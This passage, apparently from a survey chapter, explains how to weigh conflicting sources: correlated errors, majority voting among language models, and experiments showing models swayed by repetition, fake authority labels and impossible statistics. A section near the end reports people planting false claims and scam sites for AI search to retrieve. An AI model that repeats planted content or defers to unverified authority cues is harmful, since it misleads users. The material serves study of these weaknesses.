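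Suppose ten news sites report that a factory has closed. Seven of them rewrote the same news agency dispatch, and three sent their own reporters. The seven always err together, while errors at any other two sites are unrelated. Errors therefore have a correlation of 1 in 21 of the 45 pairs of sites and 0 in the other 24. The average correlation is 0.47, and the ten sites count as only 1.9 independent sources.

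A reader who noticed the copying could count the dispatch once, leaving four independent sources. Counting every copy is worse, because seven copies of a mistaken dispatch outvote three reporters who got the story right. Sources can also share errors without copying each other, for example if all three reporters called the same company spokesman.

To calculate r, somebody has to know which answers were wrong. The reports show only how often sources agree, and two sources can agree because both are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem for two AI models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, both accept the same false claim with probability

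p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both would accept the same 0.5 percent of false claims. If the weaker model also made every mistake the better one made, both would accept the same 5 percent. A user who knew each model's error rate exactly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often they fail together.

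Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and anyone can count it without knowing arithmetic. In tests of 15 models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the method could establish without the answer key that at least 11 percent were false.

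But the method misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because the model's answers are consistent. It would also miss the error of a commentator whose view of minimum wages is mistaken but consistent. The more consistent the models are, the fewer of their shared errors the method catches.

### An impossibility theorem

Singleton and Booth, whose example of four workers labelling two pictures appeared earlier, approached truth discovery from another direction. They wrote down axioms, meaning properties that a method for ranking sources and claims might be expected to have, and proved that four of them clash:

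- **Coherence:** a source with more believable claims ranks as more trustworthy, and a claim with more trustworthy sources ranks as more believable.
- **Symmetry:** the ranking depends on who claims what, not on the names of the sources or claims.
- **Monotonicity:** support from an additional source always improves a claim's position.
- **Per-object Independence:** the ranking of the answers to one question depends only on what sources say about that question.

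The four workers disagree about the first two pictures. For the first, worker s answers f and worker t answers g. For the second, s answers h, while t, u and v all answer i.

1. Per-object Independence allows the method to consider only the first picture when it ranks f and g. Each has one supporter, so Symmetry makes them tie.
2. On the second picture, h has one supporter and i has three. Symmetry and Monotonicity therefore put i above h.
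3. Worker t's two labels are now at least as believable as those of s, and one is more believable. Coherence makes t more trustworthy than s.
4. Coherence then puts g above f, because g has the more trustworthy supporter. That contradicts the tie in step 1.

No method can therefore satisfy all four axioms. Singleton and Booth also proved that any method with the last three must rank the answers to each question by counting votes. They recommend giving up Per-object Independence, because truth discovery is meant to use a source's answers to other questions as evidence of its reliability, which this axiom forbids. They propose a weaker version, under which a method ignores claims only if no chain of shared sources and questions connects them to the claim at issue.

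The theorem therefore does not rule out truth discovery. It also has limited relevance when some sources deceive or copy others, because Singleton and Booth assume that sources are independent and act in good faith. Without that assumption, Monotonicity is a bad rule, because support from a habitual liar should count against a claim and support from a copy should not count at all.

None of the axioms requires the top-ranked claim to be true. If every source were right only 20 percent of the time, a method could satisfy all the axioms Singleton and Booth want and still get most answers wrong. The identification problem is therefore the more serious obstacle for an assistant that has to decide what is true.

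### When non-experts can find the truth together

Reports can reveal the truth under stronger assumptions about how sources go wrong. *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources* (Singleton and Booth, 2024) studies sources that each know about some things and not others. It assumes that every source reports everything it considers possible and nothing its expertise rules out.

Their example involves two medical conditions, p and q. A doctor can tell by examining a patient whether the patient has at least one of them, but not which. A technician has a blood test for p and knows nothing about q. Patient A has only q. The doctor reports that the patient has p alone, q alone, or both. The technician reports that the patient has q alone or neither. Only q alone is consistent with both reports, so together they give the right diagnosis, although neither source could have made it by itself.

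Patient B has both conditions. The doctor reports the same three possibilities as before, while the technician reports p alone or both. Two possibilities remain, so the reports don't show whether B has q. Judging by their report, the technician can't distinguish patients who have both conditions from those who have only p.

Singleton and Booth prove that the reports settle a claim if and only if some set of true statements, each within some source's expertise, together implies the claim or its denial. A wide spread of expertise across the group therefore helps to establish the facts. However, it is easier to establish how much a particular source knows when that source knows less. If a source can distinguish every combination of ten conditions, a method would need at least 1,023 different cases to establish the full extent of the source's expertise.

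They also found that a successful method has to make provisional assumptions about which sources are experts. If a source has reported only that p is true, and never that p might be false, the method should treat it as an expert on p until it reports that p might be false. A method that accepted only what followed logically from the reports would never find the truth in cases like this.

An assistant usually has much less favourable conditions than these. In the example, a source that lacks expertise eventually shows it by reporting both possibilities. People who are wrong about vaccines rarely say that they might be wrong, and newspapers don't publish every account they can't rule out. The assumption also excludes sources that are right only 20 percent of the time, so it solves the identification problem by ruling out one of the two columns in advance.

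The dispute over California's minimum wage would probably fail the condition even if every economist reported honestly, because what they can observe doesn't imply what employment would have been without the law.

### Language models as voters

An assistant could also ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer. Researchers can use questions with an answer key to measure how well this works and how correlated the models' errors are.

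*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

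The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Hard questions, which any group might get wrong together, explained only a small part of that gap. Combining the votes with Dawid and Skene's method or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11 percent of the gap across the datasets Kohli tested, even with access to the correct answers.

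The correct answers in this test were the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be interpretations of the sentences that differ from the majority's but are not necessarily worse.

Questions with a legal basis avoid part of this difficulty. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without web access 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Each question had one correct option and three wrong ones. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, whereas two models picking at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time.

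A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Manrique and colleagues found that on some of the hardest questions, models tended to choose a concrete option over "none of the above" or "both". Other hard questions depended on recent court rulings or on documents that the models had not received. Adding more models with the same weaknesses would not fix these problems.

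A user without an answer key would still usually have done better to take the vote than to choose a model at random, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 0.746. To know that Gemini was more reliable than the vote, the user would have needed correct answers or someone else's test results.

Unanimous answers can be wrong, especially when they all come from one model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer each medical question eight times. On three benchmarks, 13.4, 17.7 and 22.3 percent of its unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest benchmark, which has expert-level questions, the figure was 79.0 percent. These results reflect one model repeating its own mistakes, and a panel of different models might do better.

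### When consensus works

In the experiments in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), errors were less correlated when the answers came from different models. The average correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family, and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for the effective number of sources, 32 answers from one model count as 1.4 independent answers, while four answers from models in different families count as 1.7.

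Liu's results fit that ordering. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a majority vote among 32 answers from one model got 13 right (43.3 percent), and a vote among four different models got 21 right (70.0 percent). Thirty problems is a small sample, but different models also beat repeated sampling when Liu matched the number of answers and the models' individual accuracy.

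*SynthAVE* (2026) also found a benefit from combining judges with heavily correlated errors. It used 21 judges, made from different models and prompts, to check product information for online shops. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so they counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Adding a model from another family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

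How much unanimity is worth depends heavily on the subject:

| Voters | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models (Liu) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.5% |
| Four different models (Liu) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 23.1% |
| Four different models (Liu) | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 29.8% |
| Nine different models (Kohli) | Sentence relations (MNLI) | 9.1% |
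| One model, eight times (Wang and colleagues) | Medicine, three benchmarks | 13.4–22.3% |
| One model, eight times (Wang and colleagues) | Medicine, hardest benchmark | 79.0% |

Liu explains the difference by asking whether wrong answers scatter. A mathematics problem has countless possible wrong answers, so models that fail usually disagree with each other. In science, they may share a convention, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use when the question calls for another. Let s be the probability that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. If each of M models is independently wrong with probability w on a particular question, they all give that answer with probability

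(w · s)^M

If four models are each wrong half the time, they unanimously give the tempting answer about 0.01 percent of the time when s is 0.2 and 4.1 percent of the time when s is 0.9. Liu's full formula also lets difficulty vary between questions, which makes shared failures more common.

A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and all wrong answers are the same. Many contested claims take this form, including the claim that California's law reduced employment. The strong results on mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how far an assistant could trust agreement among several models on such claims.

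Liu also accepts that a vote won't beat the strongest model when the models differ greatly in ability, as happened with Colombian law. Choosing models from different developers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. That share depended on each probe's accuracy as well as the correlation, and a more diverse partner could be less accurate.

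### Checks from outside the group

An outside check can help correct a mistake that a group shares, but how much it helps depends on how the group's decision uses it. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a panel of seven AI judges in which an outside verification signal replaced one judge. Accuracy improved only on close votes, because changing one vote can't overturn a large majority. Close votes accounted for only 199 of the panel's 569 errors in the main test, so the single outside vote couldn't correct the other 370, where larger majorities were wrong.

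Wang and colleagues used outside evidence to challenge a consensus. When all eight of a model's answers agreed, their system searched for documents that might contradict the answer and asked the model again. On the three main benchmarks, the majority answer changed 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the time when the unanimous answer was wrong, but only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the time when it was right. The documents caused this difference, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on one benchmark.

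A change of answer is still only a sign that the original answer may be wrong. In a version of that test with neutral instructions, the model changed 12 of the 100 wrong answers (12.0 percent) and about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6 percent), so most of the answers it changed had been correct.

Corrections can also disappear if members of the group keep copying each other. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, models a record stored in 16 slots, 14 of which hold the wrong value. In an ordinary update, the system reads three random slots and writes their majority value into another random slot. An outside check writes the correct value into a random slot. Gupta examines how many checks the system needs before ordinary updates will spread the correct value instead of the wrong one.

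On average, nine checks in a row bring the number of wrong slots to just below eight, which is half the slots. Ordinary updates then spread whichever value is ahead, so the group recovers only about 52 percent of the time. Raising the probability of recovery to 95 percent takes 23 checks, more than the number of slots, because random checks often land on a slot that is already correct. Sixteen checks would guarantee success if each went to a different slot, and a single check would be enough if the system could copy its result everywhere.

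Checking early also helps in this model. When Gupta simulated 12 checks over 128 updates, making them all at the start left an average of 30 percent of slots wrong at the end. Spreading them evenly left 69 percent wrong, because the majority kept overwriting the corrections. A small experiment with two language models did not settle whether timing has the same effect in practice. The simulation also assumes that the checks are always correct, so it applies to disputes in which somebody has access to ground truth but hasn't yet used it everywhere.

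### What a sample of ground truth would add

A few known answers can solve the identification problem. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, give the example of two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a certain condition. The reports alone give no reason to prefer either doctor. But one of them had said that an earlier patient didn't have the condition, and a reliable blood test showed that the earlier patient did. That is a reason to trust the other doctor about the new patient, who hasn't been tested.

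The sample can be small if the difference between sources is large. A source that is right 80 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of getting at least six of ten checked answers right, while a source that is right 20 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance. Ten checked answers are therefore usually enough to tell which column of the table at the start of this section applies.

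Telling two good sources apart takes far more checked answers. If one is right 84 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, the expected gap exceeds the usual margin of error only after about 700 checked answers from each. The same difficulty affects tests of truth discovery algorithms, whose scores often differ by only a few points. *From Appearance to Essence* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) compared twelve methods on artificial data and got the correct ranking only with known answers to about 60 percent of the questions. Real datasets usually have them for less than 10 percent, and one popular set of biographical details has them for 0.069 percent. Many published rankings of these algorithms may therefore be unreliable.

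The sample also has to come from the same kind of dispute. Wang and colleagues used medical questions with known answers to set a threshold for whether their system should trust a unanimous answer or decline to respond. With a threshold from the same benchmark, the system answered 55 percent of the unanimous questions and was wrong on 9.0 percent of those, compared with 13.4 percent if it had answered them all. When they pooled questions from two medical benchmarks, they found no threshold that met their standard of reliability, because unanimous answers were wrong more often on one benchmark than on the other.

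Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result with a detector for false claims that two models both accept. It ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82 percent of the time on the kind of data it had trained on, but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent. A source's record on flight times or mathematics is therefore weak evidence about its reliability on the effects of a wage law.

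For some contested claims, researchers can create test cases where they know the correct answer. An economist can apply a method for measuring job losses to states that didn't change their minimum wage, where the correct estimate is zero. A method that regularly finds losses there is unreliable. The economist can also add an artificial loss of known size to the data and see whether the method detects it. Such tests could show which team's methods deserve more weight on California, but some doubt would remain because those states may differ from California in ways that matter.

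## Whether language models trust the right sources

When people can't check a claim themselves, they usually consider who is making it. An assistant that finds two conflicting pages can do the same with source cues, visible signs of reliability such as an official name, a good track record or technical language. Philosophers have long studied how people judge whom to trust, and assistants face many of the same difficulties.

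### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other can reasonably decide which one to believe. The layperson has no opinion on the subject worth relying on, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that are still available, each with a weakness:

1. The experts' arguments. A novice usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That suggests that the first expert knows more, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.
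2. Agreement from other experts. This adds nothing if they all simply took their opinion from one person.
3. Credentials and ratings. These show that other experts accept someone's methods and basic beliefs, so they are another form of agreement and have the same weakness.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies sponsored. But often both experts have an interest, and outsiders can rarely see a bias that a whole field shares.
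5. Track records. Goldman thinks these may be the best evidence, but novices can seldom get them. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses.

Goldman argues that novices can check some experts' track records without sharing their knowledge, because some hard questions become easy later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Novices can then extend some trust to the people whom proven experts trained or recommend. However, novices will never be able to see the effect of California's wage law for themselves in this way.

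### When agreement counts

Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Bayes' theorem shows why a novice shouldn't count them. Let H be a claim, X the guru's belief in it and Y a follower's belief in it. Learning that the guru believes the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

Learning that the follower agrees multiplies the odds by a further

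P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

Suppose a guru believes 80 percent of the true claims on some subject and 20 percent of the false ones. The guru's belief in a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, so even odds become 4 to 1. A follower who repeats everything the guru believes would agree whether the claim was true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 even after a thousand such followers agree. A follower who repeats only 40 percent of the guru's beliefs also adds nothing, if true and false beliefs are equally likely to be among them. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. But if a follower adopts 80 percent of the guru's true beliefs and only 40 percent of the false ones, that follower's agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1.

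Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that dependent opinions aren't always worthless, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name, explains the reply with the example of climate change. Climate scientists are good at recognising which of their colleagues know what they are talking about, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. So even if most of them took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their choice of those colleagues over others is evidence that those colleagues are right. In the formula, the agreement of scientists who follow them has a factor above 1, because these scientists are more likely to adopt a true belief than a false one.

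Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes that an opinion adds nothing if someone could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, the two answers are equally likely to be right, because everyone who goes by the strut was bound to agree, even without copying anyone.

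An assistant that searches the web must constantly distinguish between pages that repeat a claim and pages that evaluate it, though the two may look much the same. A page that reprints a press release adds nothing to the release, while a page by a specialist who compared several rival findings and chose one adds the specialist's judgment.

### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which sources language models prefer when they have nothing else to go on. The researchers took invented people, buildings and organisations and changed one fact about each, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, both equally plausible. They attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505, and had 13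 open-weight models choose between them. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.)

Their measure is the change in a model's answer when the sources appear:

preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

If a model gives description A a 50 percent probability without sources, and 65 percent when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't look like a preference for a source.

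Overall, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which source was more credible, they usually gave the same ranking, but in 38 of 195 comparisons their answer reversed the preference shown by their earlier choices. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model which sources it trusts.

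Preferring a civil registry to an anonymous account is sensible, but the preference was fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media in three ways:

| Evidence from social media | Average shift towards social media, in points | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| One user, description shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, description shown twice | 33.9 | Social media |
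| Two users, description shown once | 6.2 | Government |

A second user making the same claim might add evidence, but showing the same user's text twice does not. The models, however, reacted strongly to the repeated text and only slightly to the additional user. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition in favour of social media from 33.2 points to 7.2 in one small model.

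The models in this experiment had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step, and most of them date from 2024. But later work also found that a few words about a source can change an answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) added a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, this overturned 45 to 88 percent of the trivia answers they had first got right. Misleading context can change even answers that a model gives consistently. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it reduced one model's accuracy to 33.8 percent on 995 questions that the model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30.

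Models also differ in how they respond to a stated track record. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompt described a source as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and the source then gave a wrong answer. Gemma followed it 1.3 percent of the time when the stated accuracy was 20 percent and 58.6 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude's rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 percent, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Giving more weight to a source that is right 90 percent of the time may be reasonable, but the only evidence of its accuracy here was a sentence in the prompt, and anyone could write the same sentence on a web page.

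### Statistics that can't be right

Precise figures and a description of methods are source cues too. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources made conflicting estimates. The subject was customer retention for an investor, the return on an advertising campaign, or how common a disease was. In the main comparison, an analyst disagreed with everyone else, and Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst supported the estimate. They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

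SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's estimate and c is the average of the others' estimates. The index is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one chat, the others put customer retention at about 82 percent and the analyst put it at 49 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52 to 55 percent. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

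Some of the analyst's statistics were impossible. In the retention case, the analyst might report a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent from 2,400 customers. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 · √(0.75 · 0.25 / 2400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points either side. The analyst's margin of 0.03 points is more than fifty times too small. In the advertising case, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that divided 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease case, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that are too noisy for it to exceed about 0.75.

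The models could often spot these flaws when they reviewed the claim alone. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20 percent of the time. No model found the advertising flaw more than 23 percent of the time, possibly because the models didn't know enough about the test.

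In the chat, however, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. Five of the models showed their reasoning, and in the retention case they questioned the confidence interval in only 12 to 29 percent of trials. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three quarters of the time. Sonnet wrote that the interval seemed unrealistically precise, then gave the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI".

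When the analyst used technical language and methods from an unrelated field, the estimate had hardly more influence than a bare assertion. So the models responded to whether the text read like competent analysis, but mostly not to whether its numbers were possible. Pradhan and Goley found a similar pattern in the internal activity of two models. Their probes distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim appeared alone, but did little better than chance when it appeared in the chat.

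A general instruction to think critically had no meaningful effect. Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks that would expose the flaws. The analyst's influence changed as follows:

| Model | Impossible statistics, before → after checklist | Valid statistics, before → after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
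| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

The checklist clearly reduced trust in the impossible statistics in three models, but it also reduced those models' trust in the valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. That seems a little harsh, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. The checklist is still an unrealistic remedy, since its writer must know in advance which flaws to look for.

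### Recognising the better source without using it

A verified track record is harder to fake than a confident tone. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether 13 models would use one. In their invented scenarios, two sources make conflicting reports, for example about where an object is. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supported. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else.

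The effect of the swap is the change in how often the model chooses a given report, B:

effect = P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | B's source has the worse record)

A model that chose B 90 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second would have an effect of 70 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues didn't mark either report as correct. But other things being equal, the source with the better record is more likely to be right, so a model that used this evidence well would always choose that source and have an effect of 100 points.

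They also measured whether models cared about independence. One test varied three things at once: the sources' records, the quality of the evidence, and whether the reports came from separate original records or a shared one. Another test had two people make the same claim, either by passing on a single original record or by each passing on a different one. The table gives the main results for five models, with the effects in percentage points:

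| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence, first test | Effect of independence, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

All five models could almost always identify the source with the better record, but when the records changed, Qwen never changed its choice and GPT-6 Sol always did. A developer who tested only whether a model could recognise a reliable source would have rated all five about equally.

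Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record, while GPT-5.4 mostly ignored the records and was influenced far more by independence. In the first independence test, the records also varied and decided almost all of GPT-6 Sol's choices, which may explain its low score. Independence did affect its choices in the second test, where the records were not a competing factor. Still, a user who switched from one model to the other could get a different answer from the same evidence, with no sign of what had changed.

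These newer models were also less susceptible to repetition than the ones that Schuster and colleagues tested, though not uniformly. Repeating a single report moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 towards it by 2.7 and 17.3 points respectively, but moved GPT-6 Sol 23.0 points away. Some models also responded to features that are not evidence. Changing the order of two reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points.

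Better instructions can change which evidence a model uses, as Zhang and colleagues found with three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts before the question raised the effect of a source's track record from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. When they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them, the effect reached about 65 points in both. The smallest model hardly responded to track records under any instruction, although the rule increased the effect of independence on its answers. So some models could use the evidence once they were told how, but whoever wrote the rule had already decided how much each kind of evidence should count.

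### Why a perfect ranking would still fail

GPT-6 Sol's results show that a model can apply a simple ranking without fail. An assistant could presumably do the same with a fixed list that put government agencies first, then scientific journals, then newspapers and so on. It would still make mistakes, because no fixed order is right for every question.

A newspaper might be right about local politics 95 percent of the time and about medicine 70 percent of the time, while a doctors' blog is right about local politics 60 percent of the time and about medicine 90 percent of the time. Over an equal mix of both subjects, the newspaper would average 82.5 percent and the blog 75 percent. A list that ranked sources by these averages would therefore choose the worse source whenever the two disagreed about medicine. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist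 J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have reversed that judgement.

Separate rankings for each subject would help, but institutions also make mistakes and have interests. Schuster and colleagues think that trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people with little power sometimes know things its official account leaves out. They conclude that developers could not teach a model a ranking that is perfect in every context. If a company and its regulator both deny a safety problem that a junior employee has documented, ranking them by status would give the wrong answer.

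Rankings also give people a reason to imitate whatever ranks highly. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a confident manner is an especially poor guide in settings such as court, where people pay well for it. Inventing a confidence interval costs much less than coaching a witness. Pradhan and Goley found that analysis that looked sound had the most influence when the analyst was the only one disagreeing, as someone trying to introduce a falsehood that nobody else supports would be.

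Another way to use source cues is to have the model rate the trustworthiness of each page it retrieves before answering. *ConflictScore* (2026) tried this in a preliminary experiment, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the choice of source first among the field's open questions. It proposes tests that vary a source's authority separately from the persuasiveness of its writing, and that count how often a model changes its answer when it shouldn't as well as when it should. A model that always adopted the last claim it read would change its answer in both cases.

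### Content planted for AI systems

People already publish false material hoping that AI systems will retrieve it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in about a third of its tests. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an academic study from later that year, found far fewer cases and argued that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects about which better sources had published little. If this is right, the danger is greatest for obscure questions, where an assistant has few other pages to compare.

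Reports from 2026 suggest that planting a claim can take little effort. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, described research showing that people can influence AI answers by manipulating public web pages. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"), reported that AI search could trust ordinary users' comments more than reliable sources. Schuster and colleagues found the opposite ranking, which suggests that a model's preferences between labelled sources in an experiment may not predict how it treats a page of search results.

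Some of the people who feed misinformation to AI systems are activists or pranksters. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that is devoted to doing this. Misinformation groups once got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A BBC journalist, working alone, falsely claimed to be a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users.

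Chatbots sometimes recommend fraudulent shopping sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, some impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it. The owners may have built these sites to deceive people or ordinary search engines rather than chatbots, but cues such as a familiar brand name helped the fraud either way. Smaller brands, which probably have fewer genuine pages, were the most affected.

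### What source cues still do well

An assistant should still consider who is speaking. Some sources have authority because they create or record the fact in question. The text of California's law, for example, determines which restaurants the law covers, so the assistant only has to make sure that it has the real and current text. Models use such sources well once they have them. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that stated the answer, the more capable models, including those that had ignored the track records, chose correctly at least 96 percent of the time.

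An assistant can also use cues to decide what to check more carefully. A drug company's sponsorship of a study is a good reason to search for an independent one, though it doesn't prove the study wrong. An implausibly precise figure is a reason to run the calculation separately, since the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment often detected a flaw when they examined the claim alone. When the correct answers to similar questions regularly become known, as with weather forecasts or election predictions, a source's verified track record is strong evidence of how reliable its next answer will be.

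In the dispute about California's jobs, an assistant could use source cues to discount repeated findings and allow for the interests of rival institutes, but not to choose between Clemens and Dube. Both are academic economists who publish their methods, and their records can't be compared because nobody has a list of past wage laws whose effects are known.

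## How accurate AI assistants are on live disputed claims

To score an assistant, testers need correct answers, so most published tests use claims that fact-checkers have already settled. Many of these claims are easy to get wrong because somebody is spreading the false version or the rules have recently changed. Few are like the claim about California's jobs, which informed people still dispute after studying the evidence.

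### False stories in circulation

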